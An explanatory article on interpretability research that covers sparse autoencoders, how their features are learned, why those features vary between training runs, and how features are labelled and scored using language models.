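# Sparse autoencoder features, vocabulary-labelled directions and the cost of labelling

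## Activations, directions and what it means for one to carry a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output from the numbers inside it. A language model produces a long list of these numbers for each piece of text at each stage of processing, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much of their work is searching for directions in that space that represent concepts, such as Spanish or spiders. When they find a direction, they want to name it and know how far to trust the name.

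Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is active on Spanish texts and not on others, so she labels it "Spanish". Whether the label is right is a separate question from whether the model uses the direction, as an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) shows. Anthropic's researchers gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage without naming the language. Their direction for the word "Spanish" was active about equally often in all four tasks they tried. They then replaced it with the direction for "French". When the prompt asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the prompt asked for a continuation of the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

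So the label fitted in both tasks, and the direction mattered in only one of them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes that vector through a series of layers. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about naming directions, studies GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2-small, an old model that researchers like because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

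Both are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 120 activations, counting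 one per token after each layer.

The model turns its final activation into a prediction using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's row by the final activation, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product of the two vectors, and for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way. Each row of W_U is therefore a direction already labelled with a token, though strictly the label applies only at the last layer.

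The dot product of an activation with a direction of length 1 is the amount of that direction the activation contains. Researchers who look for concepts this way rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The idea is still a hypothesis, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent work on concepts whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

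### Why single neurons are hard to read

It would be much simpler if every coordinate of an activation stood for one concept. In the residual stream there is no theoretical reason to expect this, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and add to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates. (Theory isn't the whole story. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates do behave specially in practice, and provisionally blames Adam, the standard training algorithm.)

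The neurons inside the MLP blocks look more promising. Each neuron passes its value through its own nonlinear function, so training somewhat favours lining concepts up with individual neurons. Yet many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that became active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which makes it hard to label.

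The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

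Three directions in a plane are enough to show how the sharing works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. The directions can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Any two are 120° apart, and their dot product is −½.

If one concept is present with strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½. The common nonlinear function ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which recovers the correct strengths exactly. If two concepts are present at strength 1, the reading for each is only ½. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no concept is present.

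This false or missing signal from overlapping directions is called interference. Superposition is useful when concepts are sparse, that is, when few are present at once. It also gets easier in higher dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a known lower bound on the overlap between the most-overlapping pair in a set of directions. The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.036 for 50,257 directions in 768 dimensions, the sizes in GPT-2-small. The actual overlap can be larger, and small overlaps add up when many concepts are active together, but the low bound makes the crowding look manageable.

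Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can lie at right angles to each other and still be turned 45° away from the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. Elhage and colleagues also say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Under either explanation, it makes sense for someone trying to read a model to look for directions and not expect them to line up with neurons.

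### Two ways to get a direction with a name

One method is to learn the directions first and name them later. Researchers collect many activations and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction. The training rewards accurate rebuilding from few entries, not directions that are easy to describe. Each feature therefore has only an index number until a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a label.

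The other route starts from the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the rows of the unembedding matrix unchanged to activations from earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, the method behind the Spanish experiment, first corrects for the average effect of the later layers on an activation. Both give one direction per token, labelled with the token's text, so nobody has to read through examples to write the label. But *J-Space* (2026), a plain-language article on the site Hugging Face, notes that the Jacobian lens handles concepts that don't fit into one token awkwardly, and that it can entirely miss information that isn't yet in a form the model can put into words. A sparse autoencoder can pick up both.

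One hybrid method, VASAE by Zhang and colleagues, is a sparse autoencoder whose training pulls its directions towards token embeddings, so that each direction can be named after a nearby token.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

To test whether a direction matters, researchers change how much of it an activation contains while the model runs, and observe the output. They call this an intervention, and three kinds are common. Ablation removes a direction from the activation. Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the activation. Swapping exchanges the amounts of two directions, such as "Spanish" and "French", without changing the rest of the activation.

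A two-dimensional example shows what removal involves. Let the activation be (4, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

- The dot product is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, so the activation contains 4 units of the direction.
- Four units of the direction make the vector (2.4, 3.2).
- Subtracting that from the activation leaves (1.6, −1.2).

The dot product of the remainder with the direction is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, as it should be. Removing the component along a direction in this way is called projecting the direction out.

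The ablation can also unintentionally change the reading for another concept. Suppose that concept has the direction (1, 0). Its reading falls from 4 to 1.6 because the two directions overlap, so removing one removes part of the other. This is a constant concern in a model with many overlapping directions, so careful experiments compare an ablation with the removal of other directions, including random ones.

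### Readable, used, in control

Calling a direction in a model's activations "the Spanish direction" can mean any of three things, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish: information about Spanish can be read from the direction, the model uses the direction in a computation, or changing the direction controls the model's behaviour. They also warn that a name can make an interpretation look more complete than it is. This applies to the tokens their own method assigns, too.

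Calling a direction **readable** is the weakest claim. It needs evidence that the direction is active when the concept is present and inactive when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues would look at the texts that activate the direction most, its activity across many prompts, and neighbouring directions that might fit the label just as well. To measure readability, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations.

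Both high and low probe scores can mislead. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which answer, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Researchers check for this by giving word types random labels and testing whether the probe does just as well on those. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues store two independent concepts in one dimension, with opposite signs. As the concepts become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either.

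**Used** is a claim about the model's own computation, and reading information out of the activations cannot establish it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model depends on the information. The natural test, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* credits to Elazar and colleagues, is to find the direction with a probe, remove it and measure how much the model's performance changes. A large change suggests that the model was relying on something in that direction. If performance does not change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also want evidence about the circuit around the direction. That includes activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another,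 and tests of which later components depend on the direction.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between the information that can be read from a model's activations and the information the model uses. It broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features once by how well they lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their features. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large set that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for a random set. The probe-only features did change the probe's own reading. This is one probe in one model, but it is a clear case of a direction that gives an observer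 more information than the model uses.

Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of transformers that count objects in images, where the activations at the objects' positions influenced the count. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them did not affect the count.

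Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. In the Spanish passage, the model used that direction to pick an author but did not need it to keep writing Spanish. A claim that a model uses a direction is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

**Control** is what matters to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. The claim is that pushing on the direction shifts the output predictably, for instance towards a more formal or cautious style. Testing it requires intervening on many different prompts, checking that the text stays coherent, and comparing the results with pushes of the same size in random directions.

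If steering along a direction changes a model's output, that does not prove the model uses the direction when it isn't steered. Steering can add far more of a direction than ordinary text ever produces, and it also changes the activation along every direction that overlaps with the steered one.

On Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about a feature, a causal claim requires that the intervention change the output through the pathway the researcher proposed. At the top level, an account must correctly predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it. The researcher with the Spanish direction would have to predict which prompts will turn French after the swap and which won't.

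## How a sparse autoencoder learns its features, and why they arrive without names

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Copying is trivial if the network can pass everything straight through, so the designer restricts the code, the intermediate representation from which the network rebuilds the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the two usual restrictions. A traditional autoencoder has a code smaller than its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a much larger code, but only a few of its entries can be active at once.

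In interpretability work, a sparse autoencoder takes as input an activation vector from a language model whose weights stay fixed. It receives only this vector, not the text that produced it.

### One training step

Let x be the activation, a vector of n numbers, and let the dictionary have m features, where m is usually much larger than n. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

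W_enc is a matrix with m rows, one per feature. The dot product of a row with x measures how well the activation fits that feature. The bias b_enc has one number per feature, which sets how large the dot product must be before the feature becomes active. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, giving f, a list of m activation strengths, f₁ to fₘ.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

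Each of the m columns of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results together with a second bias, b_dec, of n numbers. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction.

Training lowers the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activation strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. After each batch of activations, the training algorithm adjusts both matrices and both biases slightly to lower L. Training typically uses hundreds of millions or billions of activations.

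A dictionary with two features in two dimensions can be worked through by hand. Let x = (2, 1), the decoder directions be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the encoder rows be the same two vectors, and all biases be zero.

- The dot products are 2 and 1, so f = (2, 1).
- The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1), which has no error.
- The L1 penalty is 3λ.

If λ is 1, the loss is 3. Training can reduce it to 2.5 by shrinking the strengths to 1.5 and 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 2. So the L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are, a defect that Shu and colleagues call shrinkage bias.

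Top-k SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example gives f = (2, 0), a reconstruction of (1.2, 1.6) and an error of 1. Two later designs relax the limit of k features per activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

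*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) explains that the L1 penalty also has a loophole. Halving the encoder's weights and biases while doubling the lengths of the decoder directions halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but just as many features are active as before. Researchers close the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1, or by multiplying each feature's strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

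### Why no name comes out

Nothing in the loss refers to a word. It contains only an activation, a reconstruction and a list of strengths.

Even a feature's index number is arbitrary. Suppose the two features in the example swap encoder rows, biases and decoder directions. Now f = (1, 2), and the reconstruction is still 1 × (0.8, −0.6) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). The penalty is still 3λ. The top-k rule keeps the same direction, which is now feature 2. The same is true for every possible activation, so training does not favour either order. If a researcher had labelled feature 1 "Spanish" before the swap, that label would now be attached to the wrong direction.

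Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make the same argument for dictionaries of any size. Reordering the encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way gives the same function with the same features.

By contrast, swapping the unembedding matrix's rows for "cat" and "dog", with nothing else changed, makes the model's training loss worse. The model now gives "dog" the score that "cat" should have, and the loss depends on the score of the token that actually comes next. The rows come labelled because the tokenizer ties each index to a piece of text before training starts, and the loss uses that index throughout.

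To carry a label from one SAE to another, a researcher has to match features by their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length 1. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Separately trained dictionaries often don't hold the same directions. If they did, and only the order differed, this method would recover every pair, and copying the labels would take almost no work.

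### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights set by the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and only the seed differed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, an average of about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

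Some features without a partner are meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the feature's activity. Its nearest match in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

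Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, seem to contradict this. When they compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2-small, 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But their SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found much more overlap with that design than with top-k, and less overlap in larger dictionaries.

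Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on a larger scale. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With ReLU and an L1 penalty at a similar sparsity, 81% were stable and fewer than 1% unstable, but the reconstructions captured 83% of the activations' variance, compared with 89% for the top-k SAEs.

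Training can settle on different directions in one way that the small example shows, which is that different pairs can give the same loss. If we replace its two directions with (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither of which matches an old one, x = (2, 1) still gives f = (2, 1), no error and a penalty of 3λ. Other activations would usually give one pair a lower loss, but Gerasimov and colleagues argue that in some regions of activation space they don't do so reliably. They found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace even though the individual directions differ.

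They also reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 80 features in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane within it. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

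Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

In the same GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off near 8% after ten billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B had a reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2.2% of its features met the strict test for being shared, compared with 28.9% at 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore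 poor evidence that a second dictionary contains the features labelled in the first.

Relaxing the test risks copying a label to a feature it doesn't describe. Ghosh and colleagues describe two moderately similar features that both matchings paired up, although one responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

### Larger dictionaries

Even a large dictionary may not settle on a definitive list of concepts. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its members don't break down into simpler ones. The results on seeds count against uniqueness, and the effects of changing the dictionary's size count against completeness and atomicity.

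The best-known effect of size is feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues recount an early example from Anthropic involving a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. It split into three features, one active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII characters, so the old label fits each only loosely.

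Larger dictionaries also contain features with no close counterpart in smaller ones. To find them, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on layer 8 of GPT-2-small. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. If a moved feature improved the reconstruction, it had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding them cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which shows that its dictionary was incomplete as well as coarser.

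But a larger dictionary can also lose general features, because sparsity favours features that represent combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one per combination, needs only one, so its description is sparser, but it has no separate feature for blue.

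Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an ordinary one. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature's label out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is somewhat generous, since GPT-4o-mini had been given the features' own labels when it wrote the labels of the parts. The breakdown is also far from exact, because the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions.

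### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves a researcher with narrower features that she can still recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) while looking for features that track a word's first letter. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looked like a good detector of tokens that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Yet it was inactive on the token "short", while another feature, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants.

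The sparsity penalty explains why. Whenever "short" occurs, so does a word starting with S. Suppose the two concepts have directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Two separate features rebuild the activation with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions can rebuild it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on this word, the reconstruction is still perfect and the L1 penalty is 29% lower.

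Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When they made the second concept occur only alongside the first, the first feature activated for its concept only when the second was absent, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of both concepts.

In Gemma, they tested whether feature 1085 was standing in for feature 6510. On the word "short", ablating feature 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After they projected the "starts with S" direction out of feature 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect. This is strong evidence of absorption for this one word. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.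 Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction.

The texts on which feature 6510 is most active all fit the label "starts with S". The exceptions are among the texts where it is inactive, so someone who labels the feature from its top examples alone never sees them.

### What newer training methods change

Matryoshka SAEs address splitting and absorption by arranging the dictionary in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the features that come after it. In Ghosh and colleagues' version, the first group holds 512 of the 16,384 features, or one thirty-second. If a general "starts with S" feature is in that group and a "short" feature is in a later one, the general feature must still activate on "short", because the first group has to reconstruct the activation without the later feature.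 More data can't replace this change in design, because Ghosh and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce absorption.

Nesting also removes some of the freedom to reorder features, because swapping a feature in the first group with one in the last changes the loss, though swapping two within a group still doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2025 method that goes further by training longer and longer runs of the feature list to reconstruct the activation, which makes the order more consistent between seeds. A feature's index then indicates roughly how early it is needed, but still doesn't give it a name.

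Other methods target seed dependence directly. Brzozowski and Chung noticed that the dot product of a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction is usually near either 1 or 0, and that features near 0 are mostly uninterpretable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar two-cluster pattern in the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Brzozowski and Chung's method, aligned training, forces the dot product to equal 1 for every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, it made dictionaries from different seeds more alike and almost eliminated dead features, which never become active. They tested only two fairly small models. A rival method, archetypal SAEs, anchors directions to points derived from the data, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute its apparent stability to the runs having shared a starting point.

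Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained several SAEs, pooled their features, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs to produce one dictionary.

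### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose still regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, one of many possible. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is reasonable for a researcher who labels one dictionary, tests the features she needs and makes claims only about those, though how well such features work in practice is a separate question. It helps much less when someone wants a complete inventory, for example to show that a model has no concept of deceiving its user, because even if no label in the dictionary mentions deception, a different seed or size might have produced a feature for it.

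The reply also does little to reduce the cost of labelling, because each dictionary needs its own labels. The two Pythia SAEs have 42% of their features in common, so even if a researcher could copy every label across that overlap, about 19,000 of the 32,768 features in the second SAE would need new ones. Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries contain 195,840 features in total, all for one layer of a very small model.

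Each layer of a model usually needs its own SAE. Earlier work had some success matching features across the layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started all of those SAEs from the same seed, and they suspect that the success depended on the shared seed. Matching features across models is even harder. The activations of GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B differ in length, so a researcher can't take the dot product of their feature directions and would have to compare features by the texts that activate them.

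She could save some effort by first labelling the features most likely to reappear in another training run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that six statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features are stable in this sense. Given one stable feature and one unstable one, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active. But the share of features that are stable depends heavily on the settings. After a billion training tokens, about 64% were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

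## How features are labelled, and what the labelling costs

A researcher labels a feature by reading texts that activate it, describing what they have in common, and checking the description against texts she hasn't read yet. In early work, people did this by hand. Language models can now do it for less than a cent per feature, although that price covers only part of the work.

### One feature, by hand

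The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". To label it, a researcher runs the language model on several million tokens of ordinary text, passes the activations through the encoder, and records where the feature was active and how strongly.

To label a feature, a researcher starts with the twenty or so texts that activated it most strongly. If they all contain "don't stop", she labels the feature "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". Since the strongest examples may be unrepresentative, she also reads a random sample of the texts that activated the feature, including those that activated it weakly. If she finds "won't stop" there, she widens the label to include it.

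Then she takes new texts, hides the activations, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active, and checks her predictions against the real activations. Some of the new texts must be ones on which the feature is inactive. Otherwise the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" would pass because it fits every active text, even though it also fits "bus stop", on which the feature is inactive. This label has high recall (it fits most of the active texts) but low precision (many of the texts it fits are inactive). Her first label, which mentioned only "don't", had high precision and low recall.

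In 2023 Anthropic used a stricter version of this procedure on a small model with one layer. An annotator rated features and individual neurons without knowing which was which. For each one, the researchers divided the range of activation strengths into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from every interval, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings can look tidy to someone who sees only its strongest examples. The annotator formed a hypothesis about the meaning and gave each interval up to 14 points:

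- up to 3 for confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the feature made more likely to come next
- up to 3 for how specific it was.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. This was good evidence that features are easier to label than neurons. But the annotator scored only 412 intervals, from 162 features and neurons, while the dictionary had 4,096 features.

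### Simulation: predicting every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the whole procedure to GPT-4. They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but the method works on anything that has an activation strength at each token, including the features of a sparse autoencoder. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

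1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 texts together with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give a fresh copy of GPT-4 the explanation and some evaluation text without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

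The copy in step 2 is called the explainer, and the copy in step 3 is called the simulator. The correlation in step 4 is the label's score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score near 0 means there is almost no such relationship.

Suppose each word is one token and the "stop" feature's true activations on "Please don't stop the music" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. A simulator given the overly broad label "the word 'stop'" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. If the second text is "The shop is now closed", its true and predicted values are all 0, and the correlation over the ten words is 1. If the second text is "The bus stop is closed", the true values are still all 0, but the simulator predicts 10 on "stop" and the correlation falls to 0.67. Most random texts don't contain "stop", so a simulation test is likely to miss this label's mistake. EleutherAI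 therefore describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed, compared with replacing the activations with their average. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This comes closer to testing whether the label describes what the neuron does for the model. It also took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which Atkinson and Feucht say the team found to be a reasonable substitute.

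Most of the labels were poor. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, but just over 1,000 of the labels (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. Contractors who wrote labels for comparison did better than GPT-4.

Part of the problem was trying to explain individual neurons. When the team searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, those directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised for that score, so the comparison overstates the directions' advantage, but directions also scored higher than neurons in Anthropic's hand ratings.

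### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper pipeline for labelling sparse autoencoder features. They ran language models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded which features were active. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 examples of 32 tokens each in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Llama wrote a label, and a scorer model then tested it on other examples.

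The main saving comes from how labels are tested. In detection scoring, the scorer only has to judge whether each text as a whole activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that was active on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Given this label and five short snippets, the scorer picked the three containing "go back", "regression" and "were driven", and rejected one about a baritone and one about students.

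To turn such answers into a score, EleutherAI's 2024 version of the pipeline draws 50 texts on which the feature is active, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random texts on which it is inactive. The score is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active texts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects.

With the earlier label "the word 'stop'", the scorer accepts all 50 active texts. If none of the 20 random inactive texts contains "stop", it rejects them all, and the balanced accuracy is 100%. If the 20 inactive texts are instead sentences about bus stops and pit stops, the scorer accepts them too, and the balanced accuracy falls to (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. Ordinary accuracy would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, which overstates how well the label separates active texts from inactive ones.

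How demanding the detection test is depends on the texts chosen as inactive examples. EleutherAI experimented with using texts that activate features with similar decoder directions to the one being tested, since these are more likely to expose a label that is too broad.

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the token the feature responds to. The scorer sees texts that activate the feature, with some words marked, and judges whether the marks are in the right place. Given a good label for our feature, the scorer would accept "Please don't stop the music" with a mark on "stop" and reject it with a mark on "music". A label that names the right word but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it makes sense to run both.

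Fuzzing and detection, the cheaper tests, seem to match human judgement no worse than simulation does. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 texts on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two other methods did much worse. One checks whether the label helps a language model predict the active texts (0.34), and the other compares embeddings (numerical summaries) of the label and the texts (0.32).

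### When the texts don't help

Some features are hard to label from the texts that activate them because they are recognisable by their effect on the output. EleutherAI found one in a small Pythia model that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which Llama detected no pattern. Llama revised its label to mention female pronouns after processing the list of tokens whose scores the feature raised most, which included "her", "she", "herself" and "hers".

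Without reading any texts, a researcher can list the vocabulary tokens that a feature most promotes by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction instead of to an activation. A labelling method for sparse autoencoders can therefore take names from the vocabulary when the texts don't provide a label.

A test based on the texts that activate a feature is a poor fit for labels that describe the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues therefore added intervention scoring. They generate text from the model with and without an intervention on the feature, show each version to a scorer, and measure how much the intervention raises the probability the scorer assigns to the label. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation but scored only 0.6 on detection. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly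 higher intervention scores.

Some features respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and there is a simpler way to label them. EleutherAI looks for features with no more than twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then places each of those tokens among 19 random ones. If the feature is still active, context doesn't matter, and a list of the tokens may be a sufficient label. Early layers of GPT-2 have many such features.

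### What it costs to write a label

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier automated methods would have cost about $200,000.

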